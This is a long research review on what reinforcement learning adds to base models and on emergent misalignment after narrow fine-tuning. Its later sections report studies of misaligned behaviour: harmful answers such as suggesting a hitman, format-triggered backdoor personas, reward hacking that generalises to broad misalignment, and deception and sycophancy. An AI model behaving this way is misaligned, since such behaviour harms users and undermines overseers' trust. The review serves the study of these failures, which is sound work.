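Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed. N samples will probably include a solution whose probability is well above 1/N and miss one whose probability is well below it. With 1,000 samples per problem, the model in the example would almost certainly find each of the 70 more common solutions but would have only a 1% chance of finding each rare one.

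Reinforcement learning usually draws far fewer samples at a time. In a batch of 16, a solution of probability 0.01 appears about 15% of the time. A solution of probability 0.00001 appears only 1.6% of the time even in 1,600 samples, or 100 such batches. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, turns the rewards R in a batch into advantages, which determine how much training raises or lowers the probability of each response. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, gives the formula:

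advantage = (R − average reward in the batch) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If one of the 16 responses is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.26. Batches in which all 16 are wrong give no training signal, so the model would almost never learn from the rarer solution.

Average loss can hide this. Suppose model A gives the correct solution a probability of 1/20 on every problem, while model B gives it 1/2 on 80% of problems and 1/100,000 on the rest. B looks slightly better because its average loss per solution is 2.86, compared with 3.00 for A. But with 100 samples per problem, A would solve over 99% of the problems and B only about 80%. The two measures can disagree because average loss reflects the mean of log(q/π₀), while coverage depends on how often that quantity is very large.

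Long responses make loss even less informative. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e),

where KL is the divergence between the target and the model over whole responses. This divergence generally grows with the number of tokens. If it is 20, then guaranteeing a Cov_N of at most 10% would take N = e²⁰¹, or about 10⁸⁷ samples. The bound is far too pessimistic in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to the length of the problem, but coverage did not get worse. Coverage also sometimes deteriorated during training while the divergence kept improving. They prove that next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves loss, as long as the training text itself contains good responses reasonably often.

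Their proofs apply to best-of-N sampling, which draws from a fixed model. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model during training, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary, and that this is less well understood. Success on easier problems might raise the probability of solutions to harder ones, so a solution that starts with a probability of 0.00001 could become common enough to reward.

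### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies existing abilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that other researchers had trained on mathematics with RLVR. They prompted every model without worked examples.

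The RLVR models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version with 128 attempts per problem. The pattern was the same for code and for problems with images, though the starting models in those tests had generally been through some post-training already.

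A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved, where its success rate was below 5%. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the results on code, because a guessed program will almost never pass every test.

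On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RLVR model solved. In a separate training run, reinforcement learning raised the success rate for single attempts at the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but it lowered pass@256, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also examined a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its much stronger model, R1. The fine-tuned Qwen model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. They conclude that SFT on a stronger model's reasoning can add new reasoning patterns, while current RLVR stays within the base model's range. This fits the earlier point that text from a stronger model can carry far more information than a right-or-wrong reward.

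Reinforcement learning did not make full use of what the base model could already produce. Across six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training or better exploration would change the result.

### What pass@k can show

A high pass@k can depend on very few answers. If c of n samples are correct, the usual estimate is

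pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With two correct answers in 256, pass@1 is 0.8% but pass@128 is 75%. Two lucky guesses could therefore make a problem look solvable, which is a serious risk on multiple-choice tests and others with few possible answers.

A low score can be just as misleading, since base models often fail to present an answer properly. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved after reinforcement learning partly because the base model had failed to finish with a final answer in some samples. Duan excluded problems on which this happened in more than a quarter of the base model's samples.

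A model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still succeed on rare occasions, since we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 0.3%. This applies to the hardest problems in Abdulsalam and colleagues' invented grammar. The failures there show that reinforcement learning made solutions far more accessible, but not that it had no successes to build on, because a training run can draw far more than 1,024 samples and can train the model on related problems first.

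When a base model overtakes its trained version, this is partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses more alike, so extra attempts help it less. Yue and colleagues made the RLVR model's sampling more random until its responses were as varied as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model still did better. Pass@k also does not measure what happens inside a model, since two models can solve the same problems equally often by different methods. The crosscoder comparisons described earlier address those internal differences more directly.

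### Training that goes beyond its starting point

One possible explanation for Yue and colleagues' results is that reinforcement learning needs longer training to find new solutions. *Scaling Up RL* describes a long training run for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The run used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took roughly 16,000 processor-hours over eight stages. The researchers periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained. The formula for the optimal model implies that training to the optimum, resetting the reference to that model and training to the optimum again has the same effect as halving β. Each reset therefore lets the model move further from where it began.

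Single-attempt success rates improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These scores do not show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. Duan cites ProRL, another NVIDIA paper on the same trained model, as reporting that prolonged training expanded what the model could solve.

Another possibility is that SFT has usually already expanded what the model can produce by the time reinforcement learning begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found this pattern by applying reinforcement learning to checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model as it was trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. After 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, it did as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, although the model never saw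 a correct worked solution.

These figures come from successful runs. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, training failed to improve the model with some random seeds, as one would expect if the first successes were rare. The model was also given at most 32 attempts per problem, far fewer than Yue and colleagues used, so the early checkpoints might have caught up with more attempts. SFT did better than reinforcement learning on pass@32 when it used all of the roughly 23 worked solutions available for each problem instead of one.

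On harder competition problems, applying reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints was less effective. Pre-training on another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, substantially increased the gains. Making the model four times as large raised its score before reinforcement learning but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning. Drawing more samples per problem during training did not change the final result. Reinforcement learning extended what the model could do here, but its success still depended on the pre-training data.

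Composition experiments are the clearest test of whether reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, because researchers can teach the model the parts and withhold the combination. Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine string functions, argue that the claim that reinforcement learning only amplifies existing abilities holds only on tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which uses an invented grammar, reports that fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers improved it early on but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning went further.

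But Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they chained several arithmetic sub-problems together. If SFT had included examples with two parts, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on problems with three to five. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on single skills may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them, although practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

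### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that the studies disagree because they use problems of different difficulty. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems in one of four ranges, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excluded correct answers reached through wrong steps.

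On problems within the pre-training range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. Easier and much harder training problems worked less reliably. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within many, and updating the choice as the model improves.

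They also varied how much of the pre-training text consisted of two-operation problems set in a second kind of story. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the text, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to that setting. With 1%, the model could learn to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting. Although 1% is a small share, it amounted to 100 million of the 10 billion pre-training tokens.

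Qu calls the three cases described earlier amplification (complete solutions already appear), composition-limited (the model has all the steps but not complete solutions) and acquisition-limited (some steps are missing). Qu tested the idea on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134.

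Qu fine-tuned each model on F alone or on both operations, and gave some versions another 100 or 300 examples that combined the two operations. Qu then trained every version with the same reinforcement learning on problems with two to four operations. The table shows pass@64 on new problems before and after this stage. The figures after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

| What the model had practised | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
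|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

Two of the three models that had mastered both operations learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. The third, Gemma, also seemed to have produced none, but Qu later found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to learn from. This could also explain why Yuan and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues disagree, if the models that learned to combine skills were the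 ones that occasionally did so by chance.

The results give less support to the other half of Qu's framework, the test of individual steps. Models trained on F and 300 combinations scored close to zero when asked to perform G alone, yet used G correctly in some complete solutions. A developer relying on that test would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked this skill. In these experiments, the presence of a few complete solutions predicted improvement better than mastery of the individual steps did.

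### Rewards for partial progress

A reward for partial progress can make a rare solution much easier to find. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1, so it gets all five right with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. With a reward for the final answer alone, training would need about 100,000 samples to find one success. If the reward also gives credit for each step, a batch of 16 samples has an 81% chance of including at least one with the first step right. Training can make that step common, and then do the same for the next step.

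Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared the two kinds of reward. They first trained models to produce an exact line from a film, with a reward only for the complete line. Qwen2-7B's success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, while Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 0.5% to only 10%. Qwen3-8B, which never produced the line in 10,000 samples, did not improve. A reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%.

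Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one AIME problem in 3.9% of 128 samples. Training on that problem with a reward for the final answer raised the success rate to 10.2%. When another language model also gave credit during training for reaching any of five intermediate results, the success rate rose to 92.2%. Some of the successful solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution.

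Clay and colleagues conclude that, with a sufficiently detailed reward, reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The model's initial success rate of 3.9% is not negligible, since a batch of 16 would contain at least one correct answer 47% of the time. In another version of the model, they suppressed the correct answer until its measured probability was zero. Training that version with the detailed reward produced no correct answers either, although the model learned some of the intermediate steps.

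The detailed reward also gave the model information that checking the answer would not have, because the researchers had worked out five milestones for this particular problem and rewarded the model for reaching them. Part of the path to the solution therefore came from the people who designed the reward, not only from pre-training and the model's exploration. Working out milestones is practical for one problem but much harder for thousands, or for problems that nobody has solved.

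### Why weak and wrong rewards sometimes work

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on whether their answers are right. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested when this happens by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with correct, random and incorrect rewards. The table gives some of the results, in per cent. MATH500 tests competition mathematics, and Operation and SynLogic test logical reasoning.

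| Model and test | Before | Correct reward | Random reward | Incorrect reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

Wu and colleagues propose that bad rewards help when the base model already has a high pass@k on the task. They classify Qwen as strong in mathematics and both models as strong on Operation, and these are the cases where both kinds of bad reward helped. Correct rewards always worked better, and only they greatly improved Qwen on SynLogic, where it started near zero.

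Memorised test questions could have produced the same pattern. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH500 question, it completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, so it had probably seen many of the questions in pre-training. But neither model could complete any of the Operation questions, and random rewards still helped on those. The effect therefore does not require memorisation, though memorisation may contribute to the result in mathematics.

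A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something the model could already do. In mathematics, training Qwen with random rewards produced more than half the gain that correct rewards did. This is strong evidence that training selected existing behavior in that case, but the behavior may have been fairly superficial. Rewarding Qwen only for putting the answer in the right format raised its MATH500 score to 55.3%, almost as high as random rewards did.

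How training on random rewards helps is less clear. Clay and colleagues suggest that common responses appear more often in the samples and so receive more rewards by chance. This explanation is incomplete, because common responses also receive more low scores by chance. If training compares each score with the batch average, as GRPO does, the two effects should cancel on average, so something else in the training must favour common responses.

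Clay and colleagues' results show that a strong starting model is not enough for random rewards to help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Under similar training, an Olmo 3 model that had been through SFT fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, while its general knowledge and instruction following barely changed. With 10,000 varied prompts, the same Olmo model got worse in all three areas, and the Qwen model hardly improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Under Wu and colleagues' account, a model that already solves 86% of problems should benefit, so pass@k alone cannot explain when random rewards work.

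### Which problems improve

If a base model determines what reinforcement learning can achieve, separate training runs from that model should improve on the same problems. Duan tested this with eight runs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most of the runs were released by other groups, which used different data and algorithms. The main analysis covered competition problems that the starting model solved at least once but no more than about 10% of the time.

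Runs from the same starting model largely improved on the same problems. Duan estimated that a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the runs' average improvement on each problem, for both models. But on problems that both starting models could solve at least occasionally, the two models' improvements had a correlation of only 0.25. In the one model Duan checked, a problem's similarity to public training data did not explain which problems improved.

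This is good evidence that the starting model shapes the result, but its success rate on a problem, the obvious measure of coverage, correlated only weakly with improvement (0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other). Even the best measures available before training, including how often a larger model solved the problem, explained only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation. The improvements in a single existing run predicted those in a new run better.

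*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that a checkpoint's pass@k helps predict its performance after reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible, because Duan also found that final accuracy is much easier to predict than improvement. A model that starts with high accuracy usually ends with high accuracy, however much training improves it. Coverage can therefore identify problems that reinforcement learning has almost no chance of solving, but it does little to predict which of the problems that the model solves occasionally will improve.

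### New mathematical proofs

A trained model that proves a previously unproved theorem has produced a result that was not in its pre-training text. The proof alone does not show whether the model combined methods learned in pre-training, used skills built by reinforcement learning, or did both, and mathematicians may also have guided it. To separate these contributions, researchers would need to give the base model the same guidance, tools and computing time, and test which steps of the proof it could produce.

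## Which concept training picks out when several fit the data

Even if a base model already represents the concept a developer wants, later training may strengthen a different one. Suppose people show a model their poems, and raters consistently choose replies that are both honest and pleasant to read. Those choices fit the rules "tell the truth" and "please the reader" equally well. The rules conflict only when a poem is bad, and the ratings do not determine which one the model will then follow.

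### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, argued that training might settle on the right concept without any special effort. Wentworth first acknowledged that good prediction alone does not make a concept usable. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values, but nobody could point to the values in it. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest contains trees but has no variable for "tree".

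Neural networks often have a simple representation of trees, such as a single neuron or direction. Wentworth argues that this is because networks cannot track every molecule and have to summarise. A useful summary keeps the information that affects things far away and drops the rest, such as the exact position of each cell. Wentworth calls concepts that summarise the world in this way natural abstractions, and expects many different learning systems to arrive at the same ones. On this view, "human" should be one of them, and it should include information about human values, much as the concept of a tree includes branching patterns. Wentworth estimated a chance of about 70% that networks trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values.

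The rest of the argument concerns ratings, which are only a proxy for what people value because raters make mistakes and can be fooled. A system that fitted the ratings perfectly would learn to predict the raters, including their mistakes. But if the pre-trained model already represents human values simply, using that representation is an easy way to score well, and training may never find the more complicated model of the raters.

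This requires ratings in a narrow range of quality, good enough to indicate human values but too noisy for training to pick up the raters' particular habits. Wentworth accepts that no such range may exist, and gives this step a 10–20% chance if the first one holds. With a 70% chance for the first step, the combined chance is 7–14%, in line with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10%.

The window could close after only a few comparisons. Suppose pre-training makes the honest rule 1,000 times as probable as the pleasing rule, and each rule predicts that raters will choose the reply it favours 90% of the time. Each comparison in which a flattering falsehood beats an honest reply then favours the pleasing rule by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Four such comparisons give a factor of 6,561, which outweighs the initial advantage. If a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 1% of them involve a conflict,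 and raters choose flattery in 55% of those, the pleasing rule gains a net 100 comparisons, far more than the four it needs. Real training may not follow Bayes's rule this closely, but large preference datasets probably fall outside the window unless the raters' errors nearly cancel out.

One commenter on *Alignment By Default* objected that "human values" is ambiguous. It could mean whatever people use the phrase for, but the commenter argued that this concept is full of contradictions and that a system pursuing it would mostly produce displays of virtue. It could also mean what an ideal philosopher would endorse after long reflection, but the commenter said they would not recognise that concept from ten examples, so it is hardly a natural abstraction. Wentworth replied that only the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, are clearly natural abstractions, and was much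 less confident about the values themselves. This reply considerably weakens the step with the 70% estimate.

A reviewer offered a more modest version. If human values are simple to describe in terms of what a model has already learned, the model needs fewer labelled examples to learn them, though it still needs some. This is close to Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of program length, and the reviewer's claim could be true even if training usually picks out the wrong concept.

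### Representing a value without acting on it

An early test of Wentworth's first step used embeddings, the lists of numbers into which some models convert a text. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) took embeddings from an OpenAI model and found their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. The researchers then used this component to predict which of two situations a person would find more pleasant. The predictions were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 74.6% for BERT-large, an older language model fine-tuned on the whole dataset.

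Freire and colleagues conclude that pre-training gives models some understanding of human wellbeing. However, a direction that encoded only whether a text sounds cheerful or gloomy might do nearly as well on their test, and BERT-large is a weak baseline. The pleasantness of everyday situations is also only a small part of what people value. Like a probe, the test cannot show whether a model uses the information.

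*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. Harmful answers to other questions rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction taken from the model before this fine-tuning raised its honesty score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, both well above its original score. Harmful answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

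The researchers conclude that the fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that quite different directions can steer a model towards the same trait. But the fine-tuned model could still respond to the old direction while behaving less honestly than before. This supports a serious objection to Wentworth's argument, namely that a model can represent a value without acting on it.

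### Insecure code and broad harm

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of training that picks out a broader concept than its examples require. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each with a solution that contained an undisclosed security flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

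The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the more capable GPT-4.1. In one example, the fine-tuned GPT-4o suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The rules "write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit the training examples, and the model behaved as if it had partly learned the second.

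Betley and colleagues found no similar harm after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They infer that the apparent intention behind the assistant's answers matters, not just their content.

Later work found exceptions to this contrast. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the requested code. The models gave almost no harmful answers to the usual questions, but 7.1% of their answers were harmful when the prompt resembled the training data, for example by mentioning materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both kinds of prompt. GPT-4o barely showed the effect. In Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the contrast disappears in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models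 trained on requested code gave harmful answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for unrequested code. Requesting the code clearly reduces the harm in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but not in every model.

Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause misalignment even in a model that has had no ordinary assistant training. To test whether post-training creates the distinction between good and bad assistants that this fine-tuning draws on, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a programming template. The base model gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did in the same template. The exact rates are uncertain because some answers, such as a line of web code that displays "join my cult", count as both insecure code and misalignment.

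### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of this misalignment inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations for part of its pre-training text. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice, they ranked the features by how much their activation had increased on 44 test prompts. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled harmful behaviour most strongly.

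The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to speech by morally questionable characters in pre-training text. It also responds to prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. In both cases, the researchers limited the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

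Other features among the ten respond to sarcasm, satire and descriptions of what not to do. One, for sarcasm in fiction, was more active after training on obviously wrong advice than after training on subtly wrong advice, and the models' answers were also more absurd. This suggests that different kinds of bad examples strengthen different mixtures of characters. However, the autoencoder was trained on pre-training text, so it would tend to miss features that form during fine-tuning.

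The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers in one field. The model became misaligned in other fields, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Because a reward carries little information, the researchers suggest that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

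Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then traced the features to documents in a million-document sample of a public pre-training corpus. Stories about villains, domination and harmful agency came up repeatedly among these documents. This links the features to particular kinds of text, but only retraining without that text would show whether it is necessary for the features to form.

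Claims that fine-tuning reuses existing concepts have lacked a removal experiment, and a test by Nadaf comes close to one. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had a model process identical answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random set of the same size had no effect. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time.

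This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning used something already in the model. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked that learning and not just its generalisation. The directions also came from a post-trained model, so they may not have formed during pre-training.

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, a little training should also be enough to restore the original one. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

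The recovery was less complete than these scores suggest. Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned GPT-4o models 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterward, 0.41% of the models' answers were still harmful when a prompt asked for them in the form of Python code, about ten times the rate without that request. When good and bad data were instead mixed from the start, with 20% insecure code, harmful answers stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions but reached 22.3% with the coding prompt. The models had learned a conditional rule, roughly "behave badly when the task looks like code", which also fits the mixed data.

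### Inference about a character

There are three competing explanations for why narrow examples have broad effects. The first is the persona account from Marks and colleagues, in which each example is evidence about who is speaking. The second is that the broad change is easier for the training procedure to find. The third is that training defaults to whatever was common in the pre-training corpus.

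Some odd generalisations seem to favour the persona account. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), the work on archaic bird names by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, also includes a dataset that Dubiński and colleagues describe and reuse. It mixes about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all request an unusual answer format. When a new question requested that format, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this dataset gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave harmful answers to 11% of the standard questions. Otherwise it behaved normally.

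Liking Wagner is harmless and common, but the answers together fit very few people. If each of ten answers is ten times as likely from Hitler as from a typical speaker, together they multiply the odds that the speaker is Hitler by 10¹⁰. Inference about a character explains this well, and so does ease of training, since strengthening one existing representation of Hitler would improve the predictions on all 90 answers at once. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports a more ordinary example, in which fine-tuning a model to hold one narrow political stance gave it a broader, unintended ideology.

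Changing what an action implies without changing the action should distinguish the explanations better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind at Anthropic. A model that learned to exploit flaws in its scoring became broadly misaligned. When the researchers trained it beforehand on documents that broke the conceptual link between such exploits and bad character, the broader misalignment disappeared. The persona account predicts this result, but the documents might also have moved the two concepts apart in the model's activations, so that strengthening one no longer strengthened the other.

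Nadaf compared the persona account with one in which broad harm is a by-product of optimisation, by keeping the amount of bad data fixed and spreading it over four subjects. On the persona account, examples are evidence about a speaker, so bad advice in four subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad speaker than the same amount in one. Training on the mixture did produce more broad misalignment than combining the weight changes from separate training runs.

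Another of Nadaf's measurements fits the persona account less well. The first training step on unrequested insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers only about 7% more than the first step on requested code. A first step on ordinary, harmless conversation pushed it further than either. The apparent intention behind the code therefore had an effect, but a small one compared with whatever else sets the direction of an update.

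### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn only to give bad medical advice, or it could become misaligned more generally. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that training favours the general solution because it is easier. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises their reasons as follows: the general solution reaches a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text found in pre-training.

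A toy example shows how this can happen without any inference about a speaker. Suppose two adjustable numbers affect the model. Raising a makes harmful advice more likely in every field, while raising b does so only in medicine. Their combined effect on the log-odds of bad medical advice is

5a + b.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the loss, so a grows five times as fast as b. When b reaches 0.2, a has reached 1. The general change then contributes 5 and the medical one 0.2, so 96% of the new behaviour comes from a change that applies everywhere. This happens because pre-training left the model more sensitive to a, not because the medical examples favoured the general rule over the narrow one.

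Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for narrow solutions by varying the learning rate in different ways during fine-tuning. They found none that fitted the bad data equally well and was clearly less harmful elsewhere. They note that their search may not have reached any truly different solution, so the result only mildly supports Soligo and colleagues.

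Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model every ten steps during fine-tuning. Its tendency to write insecure code began to diverge from that of the control model before step 40, while differences in misalignment became visible only afterwards. This order may count against the idea that the general change is easier to learn, but it doesn't rule it out, because a small general change could affect code before it is strong enough to alter the model's usual answers to questions unrelated to code.

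Features may also overlap, so that strengthening one strengthens others with similar directions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* attributes this explanation to Minegishi and colleagues. This explanation resembles the ease-of-training account, but it predicts that misalignment will spread to concepts with similar directions, whether or not a single character would combine them.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that closeness to the fine-tuning data matters. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each of 822 ordinary prompts lay in activation space from the average fine-tuning prompt. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models.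 The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, since the researchers averaged scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best.

They also rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice without changing the content, which roughly halved the rate of harmful answers to the standard questions. Removing a misalignment direction taken from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice lowered that model's rate of harmful answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the same direction from a model trained on insecure code raised that model's rate to 15.28%. The two datasets had evidently not strengthened a single shared direction for misalignment.

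Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona, partly because models they prompted to be evil showed no consistent link between distance and harm. Their results count against the idea that a single evil character takes over every conversation equally. They are weaker evidence against the persona account, which allows the character to vary with the prompt. However, its supporters need to say in advance which prompts should bring out which character.

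Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found similar variety in behaviour. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They scored each kind by its increase after fine-tuning, as a share of the largest possible increase. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct.

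The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's near-zero score may come from its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method could not adjust some of its main components. The researchers trained each combination only once, but the profiles look more like mixtures of traits than different amounts of one character.

### How much the frequency of a concept matters

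Frequency alone doesn't explain emergent misalignment well, because most people who write insecure code are presumably careless rather than malicious. Frequency could still matter as part of the other two explanations. In the persona account, it sets the prior probability of each character. It may also determine which representations pre-training makes strong enough to change easily.

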